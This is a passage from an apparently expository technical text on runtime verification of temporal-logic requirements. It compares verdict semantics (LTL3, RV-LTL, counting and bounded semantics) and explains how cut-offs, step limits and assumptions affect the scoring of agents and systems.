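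The fourth example, "X p or GF p", is true as soon as the second state has p. If the second state lacks p, the formula's truth depends on GF p, and the trace is ugly from then on. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, lists this formula as not monitorable because he uses the no-ugly-prefix definition, but it is weakly monitorable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes weak monitorability as meant for requirements like this one, which fail the stricter definitions but are still useful to monitor.

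The two lenient definitions also differ when an engineer combines requirements. Amjad and colleagues proved that if two requirements have no ugly prefixes, neither do their negations, their conjunction or their disjunction. Weak monitorability, however, can be lost in a conjunction. Both "GF b or X a" and "GF b or X(not a)" are weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to GF b, on which no verdict is possible.

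Monitorability in the third sense is still a weak property. Amjad and colleagues show that adding an escape event to a requirement is an easy way to achieve it. An example is "the service settles, or a human operator eventually takes over". Every finite trace has a good continuation, in which the operator takes over at the next step. If no operator ever does, observation cannot decide the requirement, just as it cannot decide settle.

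All of this assumes infinite runs. Aceto and colleagues also study runs that may be finite or infinite, where the monitor cannot detect that a run has ended. In that setting, only trivial requirements have a monitor that reaches the correct verdict on every run. This is because the monitor must give a verdict on the empty run before observing anything, and since verdicts are final, that verdict applies to every other run. If all runs are finite and the monitor can detect when each one ends, every requirement is monitorable. An agent's log should therefore record whether the task terminated or the evaluator cut it off.

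### Verdicts on compound formulas

Unlike truth values in ordinary logic, the LTL3 verdicts on φ and ψ don't always determine the verdict on "φ or ψ". Before the first observation, F a and F(not a) are both open, but "F a or F(not a)" is already true, because a must either hold or fail in the first state. F b and F(not c) are also both open, but "F b or F(not c)" is open too, because b might never hold and c might always hold. A rule for "or" that used only the verdicts on the two parts would have to give the same result in both cases.

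A scorer who judges a long specification clause by clause may therefore report "open" when the answer for the whole specification is already known. "GF healthy or FG(not healthy)" is an extreme case. Each half is open on every finite trace, but the whole formula is always true, because a service either keeps returning to health or eventually stays unhealthy for good.

The monitor construction of Bauer and colleagues avoids the problem by working on the whole formula. It builds one Büchi automaton for φ and another for "not φ", and in each it marks the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite trace. The monitor reads the recorded steps and tracks which states each automaton could be in. If the automaton for φ can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can satisfy φ and the verdict is false. If the automaton for "not φ" can no longer be in one, the verdict is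 true. If both automata could still be in a marked state, the verdict is open.

On the endless-rally formula, which an unadapted Büchi check could pass after a few hits, the marked automata give "open".

In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this did not happen in the test collection. For the 54 formulas whose monitors could reach a final verdict, the number of monitor states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

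Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had also concluded that LTL3 could not be defined inductively, by building the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) claimed to have refuted this. Their August 2026 paper makes a narrower claim, that the impossibility holds for definitions that combine verdicts, whereas theirs combines sets of traces.

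Amjad and colleagues give each formula two sets, one of all traces that are enough to establish it and one of all traces that are enough to refute it. Both sets may contain finite and infinite traces. Negation swaps the two sets. For "φ and ψ", the establishing set is the intersection of the parts' establishing sets. For "φ or ψ", the union of the parts' establishing sets can be too small. For example, the traces that establish F a are those in which a holds somewhere, and the traces that establish F(not a) are those in which a fails somewhere. Their union contains every trace except the empty one, which should also be included because all its infinite continuations are in the union. Amjad and colleagues therefore follow each union with a completion step, which adds every finite trace whose infinite continuations are all already in the set. With this step, "F a or F(not a)" is true before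 the first observation, while "F b or F(not c)" stays open.

These sets give exactly the verdicts of the original definition, and the infinite traces in the establishing set are exactly those that satisfy the formula in ordinary LTL. LTL3 is thus another way of presenting LTL that adds the finite traces that already decide whether the formula holds. The proofs of both results fill more than 2,900 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

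### Formula progression

Another way to compute verdicts is to rewrite the formula after every step, so that the new formula states what the rest of the run must satisfy. This is formula progression. Given the current state, the rules are:

- A fact becomes "true" if it holds in the state, and "false" if it doesn't.
- "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place, and the scorer rewrites the parts they connect.
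- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes "(φ rewritten) or F φ".
- G φ becomes "(φ rewritten) and G φ".
- φ U ψ becomes "(ψ rewritten) or ((φ rewritten) and φ U ψ)".

We can apply this to the twelve-step run, supposing that an alarm records a fault at the start of each outage, at steps 2 and 7. Reach starts as F g. At each of steps 0 to 4 it becomes "false or F g", which simplifies to F g. At step 5 it becomes "true or F g", which is true.

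R stands for respond, G(fault → F healthy). A healthy step without an alarm leaves R unchanged. At step 2 the alarm sounds while the service is down, so the implication reduces to F healthy and the full formula becomes "F healthy and R". Step 3 changes nothing. At step 4 the service is healthy again, so F healthy becomes true and only R remains.

| Observed steps | Left of reach | Left of respond | Left of settle |
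|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | F g | F healthy and R | FG healthy |
| 7 | true | R | FG healthy |
| 8 | true | F healthy and R | FG healthy |
| 12 | true | R | FG healthy |

Respond is open at every cut, but the remaining formula differs. After 4 or 8 steps, one particular recovery is still outstanding. After 7 or 12 steps, only the standing rule about future faults remains. If the evaluator later resumes the run, the scorer needs only the remaining formula and can discard the earlier log.

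The remaining formula can also show partial progress. Suppose an agent must find a key and later open a door, written F(key and F door). Two agents hit the step limit without opening the door, so both verdicts are open. The remaining formula is still F(key and F door) for the agent that never found the key, but only F door for the one that did.

Settle shows no such progress. After a healthy step, the rules produce "G healthy or FG healthy", which simplifies to FG healthy because G healthy implies it. After a step with an outage, the result is also FG healthy. Respond behaves the same way if "fault" means "not healthy". R then implies F healthy, so a thorough simplifier deletes the outstanding recovery from the record.

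Progression needs simplification. Amjad and colleagues note that even F a, after a state with a, first becomes "true or (true and F a)", which a program must still reduce to "true". "X a or X(not a)" is true from the start, but a simplifier that applies only local rules detects this one state later. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives the same verdicts as LTL3 if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true and every formula that is never true, a result that earlier work had stated without proof. Recognising them all is slow, so practical tools often use a weaker simplifier and sometimes report a verdict late. Without simplification, the formula can grow exponentially, and some pathological formulas grow exponentially even with simplification.

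### Assumptions that close an open verdict

LTL3 considers every sequence of states a possible continuation, including those in which a robot with a broken leg gets up and walks to its goal. An evaluator usually knows something about the system that excludes such continuations. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, let the evaluator state this knowledge as a model, which is a description of the runs that the system can produce. The verdict then depends only on the model's runs that match the observations so far:

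- If all of them satisfy φ, the verdict is "true under the assumption".
- If all of them violate φ, it is "false under the assumption".
- If some do and some don't, it is open.
- If there are none, it is "out of model", because the system has done something that the model excludes.

To compute this, their monitor keeps two sets of possible situations, those in which φ can still turn out true and those in which it can still turn out false. With each observation, it moves both sets one step forward and drops the situations that don't match the observation. If only the first set is empty, the verdict is false. If only the second is empty, the verdict is true. If both are empty, the run no longer fits the model.

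If the evaluator assumes that broken legs don't heal and that a robot with one can't walk, reach becomes false when the leg breaks, and there is no reason to run the rest of the episode. Cimatti and colleagues give a similar example of a simulated bottling line, where each bottle must contain two ingredients by the time it reaches the last of three positions. A monitor with a model reports the violation soon after a fault at the first position, while a monitor without one has to wait until an incomplete bottle reaches the last.

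Assumptions can also confirm things that observation alone never could. Bollig describes a system that emits the signal p for some time, then exactly once emits either r or an error e, and then only p forever. Given this assumption, the verdict on "an error never occurs" becomes true when r appears. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) assumes that an event a rules out another event b for the next ten time units. The monitor can then reach a verdict at time 16 that depends on whether b occurs before time 20.

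Even respond and settle can become decidable. In the twelve-step example, suppose the evaluator assumes that a service that has been healthy for three steps in a row never fails again. Steps 4 to 6 are healthy, so after 7 observed steps both requirements are true under the assumption. The assumption rules out the outage at step 7, so after 8 steps the verdict is out of model. If the evaluator had required four healthy steps instead of three, the verdict would have been open after 4, 7 and 8 steps and true after 12. Nothing in the twelve steps contradicts this second assumption, but nothing had contradicted the first one before step 7 either. The verdict is only as reliable as the evaluator's reasons for believing the assumption, so a results table should state the assumption.

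*Predictive Varanus* (2026) also restricts verdicts to the continuations that a model allows, but it needs only three values because a separate check rejects traces that don't fit the model.

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) notes that assumptions can make a requirement easier or harder to monitor. The requirement "the service settles, or a human operator eventually takes over" has no ugly prefixes. But if the evaluator learns that there is no operator, the requirement reduces to "the service settles", and every prefix is ugly.

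### Is a verdict that is always open useless?

Many researchers in the field would say that an always-open verdict is useless. Aceto and colleagues suggest that monitoring is potentially worthwhile only if at least one finite run can produce a verdict, and Amjad and colleagues write that no monitor will ever be useful for the request-and-acknowledge requirement. An always-open verdict is indeed useless for comparing agents, as are weak and strong scores on settle.

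But an evaluator can discover this uselessness before running any episodes, because it is a property of the requirement and the evaluator needs only the formula to build the monitor. If the monitor has only one state and always outputs "open", no step limit will be long enough to produce a verdict of true or false. The evaluator can then add a deadline, state an assumption, or try to prove the requirement from a model of the system. A pass-or-fail rule doesn't reveal this problem, and the neutral view still returns a mixture of passes and fails on settle. Another option is to replace "open" with a provisional verdict, "presumably true" or "presumably false", which later steps may reverse.

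Some designers avoid the problem by leaving "eventually" out of their specifications. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for agents built on language models. None of the monitor's clauses concern the future, so a longer trace never changes a verdict. This approach suits a monitor that must decide immediately whether to block an action, but it can't express the requirement that the agent eventually finish its task.

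For requirements that can receive a verdict, the pass percentage depends on how the evaluator treats open runs. Reach can only be true or open, so if the evaluator drops the open runs and averages the rest, any agent that reached the goal at least once scores 100%. "Never hits a person" can only be false or open, so the same method gives 0% to any robot that had at least one collision, even if it had a thousand runs without one. Counting open runs as failures gives the usual score for reach, but then no robot can pass the collision test. Reporting the numbers of true, false and open runs separately avoids these distortions. The share of true runs is then a lower bound on the eventual pass rate, and the share of true and open runs together is an upper bound, as with the strong and weak pass rates.

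## Provisional verdicts, and when longer observation corrects them

LTL3 returns "open" on respond both for a service that has just recovered and for one that has been down for an hour. Bauer and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because requirements of this form are common in practice. Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL (Runtime Verification LTL), keeps every final verdict and splits only the open ones. If the LTL3 verdict is open, the scorer applies LTLf, which treats the recorded steps as the whole run, and puts "presumably" in front of the result.

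| LTL3 verdict | LTLf verdict | RV-LTL verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | any | true |
| false | any | false |
| open | true | presumably true |
| open | false | presumably false |

An RV-LTL monitor runs an LTL3 monitor and an LTLf monitor side by side and combines their outputs. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010), "presumably true" means that the system will presumably conform to the requirement once it has stabilised. That sounds like a forecast, which raises the questions of how often it is correct and whether a later cut-off makes it more accurate.

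### Four maxims

Bauer and colleagues derive RV-LTL from four maxims for judging a trace that is still growing:

- Existential next: X φ is "true" only if a next state is on record and satisfies φ. The one exception is a φ that always holds, such as "p or not p".
- Complementation by negation: φ and "not φ" get opposite verdicts, and never the same one.
- Impartiality: no "true" or "false" while the result could still change.
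- Anticipation: as soon as all continuations agree, the verdict is "true" or "false" accordingly.

None of the older rules satisfies all four.

| Rule | Existential next | Complementation | Impartiality | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak view | no | no | no | no |
| Strong view | yes | no | no | no |
| Neutral view (LTLf) | yes | yes | no | no |
| LTL3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RV-LTL | yes | yes | yes | yes |

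LTL3 fails only on complementation, because the negation of an open formula is also open. Four is the smallest number of verdicts that can work. If some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it, impartiality rules out "true" and "false" for both φ and "not φ". Complementation requires φ and "not φ" to get different verdicts, so the rule needs two verdicts besides "true" and "false".

Complementation is the maxim an evaluator might reasonably reject. Someone who doesn't know whether φ will hold doesn't know whether "not φ" will hold either, so "open" is an honest answer for both. Bauer and colleagues want the two verdicts to differ so that a logic cannot assign every uncertain case the same uninformative value.

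In RV-LTL, as in LTLf, moving a negation across a next operator can change the verdict. At the last recorded step, for example, "not X p" is presumably true and "X not p" is presumably false.

### Verdicts on the twelve-step run

In the running example, the service is down at steps 2, 3 and 7, and the agent first reaches its goal at step 5. "Fault" again means "not healthy". The last column adds a stricter requirement, G healthy, which means that the service never goes down.

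| Observed steps | Reach | Respond and settle | Never down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | presumably false | presumably false | false |
| 7 | true | presumably true | false |
| 8 | true | presumably false | false |
| 12 | true | presumably true | false |

After 12 steps, LTLf gives reach, respond and settle the same plain pass. The verdicts here also show that only the pass on reach is permanent.

A provisional verdict depends on the type of obligation still outstanding, not on how likely the requirement is to be met. A robot two steps into a hundred-step walk gets "presumably false" for reach, and so does a robot lying on its back with a broken leg. A migration that is running normally, with the database intact, is "presumably false" until it completes. Bauer and colleagues reason that an unanswered request leaves an "eventually" to be met, which gives "presumably false". Once every request has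 been answered, only the standing "always" remains, which gives "presumably true".

For a single settle requirement, longer observation helps in a limited sense. The provisional verdict matches the health reading at the last step. If the service settles, it is healthy at every step from some point on, so only finitely many cut-offs give the wrong verdict. If it never settles, it keeps going down, and the verdict returns to "presumably false" each time.

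GF healthy produces the same sequence of verdicts as Settle, but it holds if positive verdicts keep recurring forever, whereas Settle holds if the negative ones eventually stop.

### Two runs with the wrong verdict at every cut-off

Provisional verdicts on requirements with more than one part can stay wrong permanently. *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL* (Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider, 2012) gives two counterexamples, retold here with servers and a help desk.

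Suppose a service runs on server A or server B at every step, and must eventually stay on one of them. The requirement is "FG A or FG B". The service switches servers at every step, forever. On a finite trace, FG A is true exactly when the service is on A at the last step, so LTLf gives these results:

| Observed steps | Server at the last step | FG A | FG B | FG A or FG B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
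| 1 | A | true | false | true |
| 2 | B | false | true | true |
| 3 | A | true | false | true |
| 4 | B | false | true | true |

The LTL3 verdict is open throughout, because the service could stay on its current server from now on or keep switching. RV-LTL therefore returns "presumably true" at every cut-off, although the infinite run violates the requirement. Any other run in this example would get the same verdict, because the service is always on one of the two servers when the trace stops.

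The second counterexample shows the opposite error. A help desk receives two kinds of request and must eventually answer each one, which is written "G(r1 → F a1) and G(r2 → F a2)", where r1 is a request of the first kind and a1 its answer. At every even step, a request of the first kind arrives while the desk answers one of the second kind. At every odd step, the two kinds are swapped.

| Last step | Events at that step | First clause | Second clause | Both |
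|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1, a2 | false | true | false |
| 1 | r2, a1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | r1, a2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | r2, a1 | true | false | false |

Every request gets its answer one step later, so the infinite run satisfies the requirement. But some request is always waiting when the trace stops, so the verdict is "presumably false" at every cut-off. The patrol robot's task of repeatedly visiting two rooms is a simpler case of the same problem, because the robot is never in both rooms at the last step.

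In both tables, the columns for the separate clauses are enough to get the right answer. FG A and FG B each keep failing, so the service settles on neither server. Each help-desk clause keeps coming true, so the desk neglects neither kind of request. The scorer goes wrong by combining the clauses at each cut-off without tracking which clause was responsible at earlier ones. An evaluator who logs a verdict for each clause at each step can avoid this error in these two cases without any new logic.

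### Separate rules for settling and recurring requirements

Morgenstern and colleagues build the missing memory into the verdict itself by using one pair of provisional verdicts for settling requirements, such as FG A, and another for recurring ones, such as respond.

The rule for "or" is different for settling requirements. At each cut-off, the scorer looks back to the breakpoint, which is the last cut-off with a negative verdict, or the start of the trace if there is none. The verdict is positive only if the same alternative has held at every cut-off since the breakpoint.

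In the server example, the breakpoint is at first the start of the trace. After two steps, FG A has failed at the second cut-off and FG B at the first, so the verdict is negative and the breakpoint moves to the second cut-off. After four steps, the verdict is negative again because neither alternative has held at both of the cut-offs since then. This happens after every even number of steps for as long as the service keeps switching. If the service settles on B, there may be one more negative verdict, which moves the breakpoint into the stable stretch. From then on, FG B holds at every cut-off and the verdict stays positive.

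They restrict "until", and with it "eventually", in a similar way, so that a scorer can't move the supposed start of the stable stretch to a later point each time the previous one fails.

The negation of a recurring requirement is a settling one, so the scorer judges the negation by the settling rule and reverses the result. For the help desk, the negation is "some request of the first kind never gets an answer, or some request of the second kind never does". After two steps, neither part of the negation has held at both cut-offs, so the negation gets a negative verdict and the requirement gets a positive one. The requirement repeatedly gets positive verdicts for as long as the desk keeps up with requests.

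The new rules also replace the separate strong and weak next operators with a single one. With separate operators, "G X healthy" (strong next) can never pass on a finite trace, and "F N healthy" (weak next) can never fail. The scorer treats the single operator as weak inside an "always" and as strong inside an "eventually".

Morgenstern and colleagues first rewrite a requirement that mixes the two types as a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a settling requirement, a recurring one, or one of each joined by "or". The scorer then reports a list of verdicts, one per clause, each with five possible values. Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that so many values are unavoidable but leave the question open. The rules apply directly to nearly all LTL formulas used in practice, and every other LTL formula has an equivalent to which they apply.

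### What "asymptotically correct" guarantees

Two theorems connect the new verdicts to the truth about the infinite run:

- A settling requirement holds on an infinite run exactly when only finitely many cut-offs give a negative verdict.
- A recurring requirement holds on an infinite run exactly when infinitely many cut-offs give a positive verdict.

The proof for "or" shows what the breakpoint is for. Suppose the verdict on "φ or ψ" is positive at every cut-off from some point on. The breakpoint then stops moving. At each later cut-off, at least one of the two formulas has held at every cut-off since the breakpoint. Because there are only two formulas, the same one must hold at every cut-off after the breakpoint, and by induction it is true on the infinite run. This argument fails under RV-LTL because φ and ψ can alternate.

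The theorems rule out errors that no amount of observation would correct, which improves on RV-LTL, but they don't limit how long a wrong verdict can last. Suppose someone alters the rules so that every provisional verdict in the first million steps is negative, whatever the agent does. The altered rules are still asymptotically correct because they differ from the originals at only finitely many cut-offs. Yet an evaluator who stops every run at 200 steps would get a negative provisional verdict for every agent.

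A reader can't tell from the trace whether the last wrong verdict has passed. In the twelve-step run, the provisional verdicts on settle are negative at steps 2, 3 and 7. The requirement holds if the negative verdicts eventually stop, but step 7 may not have been the last. Publishing the step of the most recent negative verdict beside the final verdict would help readers judge how long the verdict has been stable. "Presumably true, last negative at step 7 of 11" tells them it has been stable for only a few steps. "Last negative at step 7 of 5,000" would justify more confidence, though it still wouldn't prove that the requirement holds.

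### Comparing the present wait with earlier ones

RV-LTL and its asymptotic version ignore how long earlier obligations took to be met. In *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018) show why this matters, using two traces of a hardware design that must eventually grant every request.

| Trace | Requests at cycles | Grants at cycles | Last cycle on record |
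|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6 | 7 |

Both traces end with an ungranted request, so RV-LTL returns "presumably false" for both. An engineer would suspect a bug only in the first. In the second, every earlier request got its grant after exactly two cycles, and the last request arrived just as the recording stopped.

Their counting semantics gives a formula two values at each position of the trace: the smallest number of steps after which it could be satisfied, and the smallest number after which it could be violated. Either value can also be "infinite", if only an endless continuation would produce that outcome, or "impossible", if no continuation would. If an obligation is still open when the recording ends, the count runs to the first cycle after the recording, the earliest point at which the grant could still come.

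The scorer then compares this count with the longest successful wait earlier in the same trace. In the first trace, the request at cycle 4 can get its grant at cycle 8 at the earliest, a wait of four steps. The longest successful wait was two steps, so the verdict is "presumably false". In the second trace, the request at cycle 7 could get its grant after one step, which is less than the longest successful wait of two, so the verdict is "presumably true".

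On the twelve-step run, this method changes one verdict on respond. After 8 observed steps, the outage at step 7 could end at step 8. That one-step wait would be shorter than the two steps the service took to recover from the earlier outage, so the method gives "presumably true" where RV-LTL gives "presumably false". After 4 steps, there is no earlier recovery to compare with, and both methods give "presumably false".

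The method also handles both counterexamples of Morgenstern and colleagues sensibly. In the interleaved requests, each kind of request has always had its answer after one step, so both clauses are presumably true. For the requirement that a signal must eventually settle on one value, Bartocci and colleagues compare two traces of thirteen steps in which the signal at first changes every two steps. In the first trace, this pattern continues to the end. The last stretch is one step long, shorter than earlier stretches that did not last, so the verdict is "presumably false". In the second, the signal holds one value for the final five steps, longer than any earlier stretch, so the verdict is "presumably true". A cut after 5 or 9 steps would have given "presumably false" for both, because the traces are identical through step 9.

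All of this assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bartocci and colleagues list cases in which it doesn't. Suppose an event p must happen infinitely often and occurs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so that each gap is twice as long as the previous one. The verdict is right for the first half of each gap, while the current wait is no longer than the longest one seen, and wrong for the second half. About half of all cut-offs therefore give the wrong verdict, however long the run. If a system has a fast and a slow mode, a request dropped in the fast mode can be judged as merely delayed because the slow mode has produced long waits. A benchmark that injects many types of fault could have the same problem, since one slow repair would extend the wait allowed for all later faults.

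The verdict can also depend on how the engineer writes the requirement. "G(F a or F b)" and "GF a or GF b" mean the same thing on infinite traces, but on one six-step trace the first is judged "presumably false" and the second "presumably true".

Reach requirements benefit least because an agent reaches its goal for the first time only once, so an unfinished run contains no earlier success to compare with. In the paper's small example of an unmet "eventually", the verdict falls back to "presumably false". Bartocci and colleagues mention that their definition extends easily to a database of traces, which would let the scorer compare against waits from other runs.

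### When the case closes

Business-process monitoring uses almost the same four verdicts under clearer names. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, study processes in which every case, such as one customer's booking, is expected to end. They therefore consider only finite continuations, and apply LTLf both to the trace so far and to the extended traces:

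| Verdict | Trace so far | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | satisfies the requirement | all satisfy it |
| Temporarily satisfied | satisfies it | at least one violates it |
| Temporarily violated | violates it | at least one satisfies it |
| Permanently violated | violates it | all violate it |

When the case closes, the trace can no longer be extended, so its LTLf verdict is final. A requirement that is temporarily violated at that point then counts as violated.

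"Temporarily violated" describes the situation better than "presumably false" because the verdict is what the result would be if the case closed now, not a forecast. RV-LTL's provisional verdicts are calculated similarly, even though the word "presumably" suggests a forecast.

The monitor is also simple to build. A standard translation turns the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces satisfying it. De Giacomo and colleagues colour each state of the automaton according to whether it is accepting and which states it can reach. For example, an accepting state that can reach a non-accepting one means "temporarily satisfied", and a non-accepting state that cannot reach an accepting one means "permanently violated". The monitor follows the trace through the automaton and reports the colour of the current state.

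One of their examples is a ticket booking with two requirements. A customer who pays must eventually collect the ticket, and no customer may both collect a ticket and cancel the registration. Suppose the customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. The first requirement is temporarily violated, because the customer could still collect the ticket. The second is temporarily satisfied, because the customer has cancelled but hasn't collected the ticket. But collecting it would break the second requirement and never collecting it would break the first, so the two together are permanently violated. A monitor for the combined formula detects this at the cancellation, while monitors for the separate requirements can't detect a violation until a later event or the close of the case.

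De Giacomo and colleagues also write requirements about the verdicts on other requirements. For example, a compensation rule can impose a new obligation once an earlier requirement is permanently violated. This works well for something like a forbidden action but badly for respond, which by itself is never permanently violated while the case is open. The compensation would start only after the case had closed, when nobody could carry it out. A designer who wants compensation for a slow recovery has to tie it to something that can happen before the case closes.

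If an evaluator's step limit ends the recording while an agent is still writing a required report, the correct entry in the results table is still "temporarily violated", because the cutoff does not make the verdict final.

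## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

An agent that is still writing its report when the recording stops has broken no rule, because "eventually" sets no deadline. If the requirement is "within ten minutes", a recording of those ten minutes shows whether the agent met it. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, note that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound" and often find an unbounded wait unacceptable.

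### Bounded operators

The formula F≤k φ is true if φ holds now or at one of the next k steps. It is only shorthand for nested next operators (X), so F≤2 φ, for example, means "φ or X(φ or X φ)". The verdict becomes true as soon as φ holds and false once k further steps have passed without it, so it is always settled within k steps.

With a deadline of k, the respond requirement becomes G(fault → F≤k healthy). *Bounded Response*, a template for writing such requirements, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of detecting a malfunction. In the twelve-step run, the outage that begins at step 2 lasts two steps, and the one that begins at step 7 lasts one. The table shows whether each recovery met its deadline.

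| Observed steps | Within 1 step: first outage | Within 1 step: second outage | Within 2 steps: first outage | Within 2 steps: second outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | missed | not begun | open | not begun |
| 7 | missed | not begun | met | not begun |
| 8 | missed | open | met | open |
| 12 | missed | met | met | met |

The one-step deadline for the first outage expires at step 3, the fourth observed step, while the service is still down, and nothing later in the episode can undo that violation. With a two-step deadline, the service recovers from both outages in time, but the latest recovery is still pending at the cuts after 4 and 8 steps.

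The whole requirement still begins with "always", so a finite trace can refute it but never confirm it, as with "never hits a person". A final pass is possible only if the evaluator also limits the "always", for example to faults in the first hour.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response requirement with a time limit has many characteristics of safety, although response without a time limit is a classic liveness property. This depends on time moving forward, so Henzinger defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. If an agent hangs and the monitor measures its deadline in log entries, no new entries arrive, the deadline never expires, and the verdict stays open. A monitor that counts seconds doesn't have this problem.

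Two logics express such deadlines in units of real time. In metric temporal logic (MTL), F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment between a and b time units from now. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds conditions on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the nearest building is at least 1.5 metres".

A deadline can also save computing time, because the evaluator can stop a run once its verdict is final. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) tried this on an industrial diesel engine model that takes five seconds to simulate one second of operation. One requirement was G[a,b](|x| > c → F[0,d] |x| < e), meaning that whenever the magnitude of the signal x exceeds c between times a and b, it must fall below e within d time units. With one choice of these parameters, their monitor ended 595 of 1,000 runs early and cut total simulation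 time from 33.4 to 27.0 hours.

### How soon the system returns and how long it stays well

The diesel requirement limits how long x can take to return to the small region, but x may leave again immediately. Similarly, a service that recovers for one step and then fails again would meet a bounded response requirement. Measuring both how long a recovery took and how long it lasted gives a better description.

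Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call these recoverability and durability. For a condition φ, a recovery deadline α and a holding time β, they write the requirement as

(not φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

The condition φ may stay false for at most α, and once true, it must stay true for at least β. The score is a pair of margins, (α − recovery time, holding time − β), and a negative margin means the system missed that bound.

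Suppose the service in the running example must recover within two steps and then stay healthy for three. The first outage lasts two steps and three healthy steps follow, so the margins are (0, 0) and the service just passes. It recovers from the second outage in one step and stays healthy for at least four. The exact number is unknown because the recording ends during that healthy stretch.

Neither (−2, 3) nor (1, 1) is better on both numbers, but the first system recovered two time units too late, while the second met both bounds. Chen and colleagues therefore first compare how many bounds each system met, and compare the sizes of the margins only to break a tie. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses the same ordering to choose between control strategies.

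The corresponding formula for settle is F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, which means that at some point within α, a stretch of length β begins in which φ always holds. Any such stretch satisfies this formula, whereas the resilience formula depends only on the first recovery. For example, if α = 6 and β = 4 and we start counting at the first outage, at step 2, the service satisfies the settling formula because it is healthy from step 8 to step 11. It fails the resilience formula because its first recovery, at step 4, lasted only three steps.

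Unlike FG healthy, the bounded formula can receive either final verdict, but its meaning depends heavily on the holding time β. With β = 2, the service in the example "settles" at step 0, since it is healthy at steps 0 and 1. β should be longer than the usual gap between outages, or services that keep failing will pass.

An evaluator can also report the two numbers without choosing any bounds. After 7 observed steps, the current healthy stretch began at step 4 and has lasted three steps. After 12 steps, the current stretch began at step 8 and has lasted four. If the episode is cut after 4 or 8 steps, there is no current healthy stretch to report.

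### A drone that ran out of recording

Chen and colleagues applied their scores to a simulated 130-second flight in which a drone delivered packages to the roofs of two adjacent buildings. They set both α and β to 4 seconds. The drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building, but its load made it climb in an unsteady spiral, and it broke this rule repeatedly on the way up. When they required resilience at every moment of the flight, one of the worst pairs of scores was (−0.25, 5.8). The drone took 4.25 seconds to get back to a safe distance, 0.25 seconds longer than α allowed, and then kept that distance for 9.8 seconds, 5.8 seconds longer than β required.

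The drone also had to stay below 120 metres. It never went above that, but its score for this rule was (4, −4), as if it had failed to stay low for long enough. The pair comes from second 130, the last instant of the recording. The formula requires four seconds of compliance from that instant too, but the recording ends there. Under the paper's definitions, every flight gets (4, −4) at its last instant, whatever the drone did. The same pair appears in the score for keeping clear of the buildings.

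Nothing is wrong with the drone. If the formula had required resilience only at moments up to second 122, the worst pair for height would have been (4, 4), because each of those moments has at least eight seconds of recording after it.

Conditions that themselves depend on future values can also require values from after the recording ends. Chen and colleagues evaluate such conditions by repeating the last recorded value, but warn that this may overestimate recoverability or durability.

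### Leaving enough time after the last trigger

The drone example leads to a rule for choosing the cut-off. If a fault occurs at time t, the system has until t + α to recover and must then stay well for β. By t + α + β the verdict on that fault is final in every case. **The cut-off must therefore come at least α + β after the last trigger, or the triggers must stop that long before the cut-off.**

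When the evaluator counts in steps, the step of recovery is also the first step of the holding time, so the last recorded step must be at least t + α + β − 1. With a two-step deadline and a three-step holding time, the outage at step 7 needs a recording up to step 11, the last step of the twelve-step run. If the run is cut off after 8 steps, the evaluator cannot decide whether that outage met the requirement.

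For more complicated formulas, Chen and colleagues add the upper time limits along each chain of nested operators and take the largest sum. For example, if something must begin within 10 time units and its own condition covers up to 6 units after that, the requirement needs 16 units.

The holding time is easy to forget when working out how long a recording must be. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested their monitor on CPSGrader, an automatic grader for virtual robotics labs. One of its tests looks for robots that keep pushing against an obstacle, using the formula F[0,60] G[0,5](right bumper or left bumper). Checking this formula can require 65 seconds of recording, but the simulations stop at 60. If a robot first hits a wall at second 57 and is still pushing at second 60, the recording cannot show whether it would have pushed for five seconds.

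Chen and colleagues' other case study, a simulated flock of 30 birds, has a similar gap. Random disturbances displace some of the birds until second 450 of a 500-second run. With α and β both at 30 seconds, judging a break-up at second 450 requires a recording up to second 510, which is 10 seconds after the run ends. SRE-Marathon has no such gap, because its final 30 minutes without new faults are longer than every repair window.

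When the evaluator doesn't control the triggers, as when real users send the requests, it can exclude every trigger in the last α + β of the episode from the score. This has to include faults from which the system has already recovered, because dropping only the unresolved ones would count quick recoveries near the end and ignore slow ones.

### Scores that measure the margin

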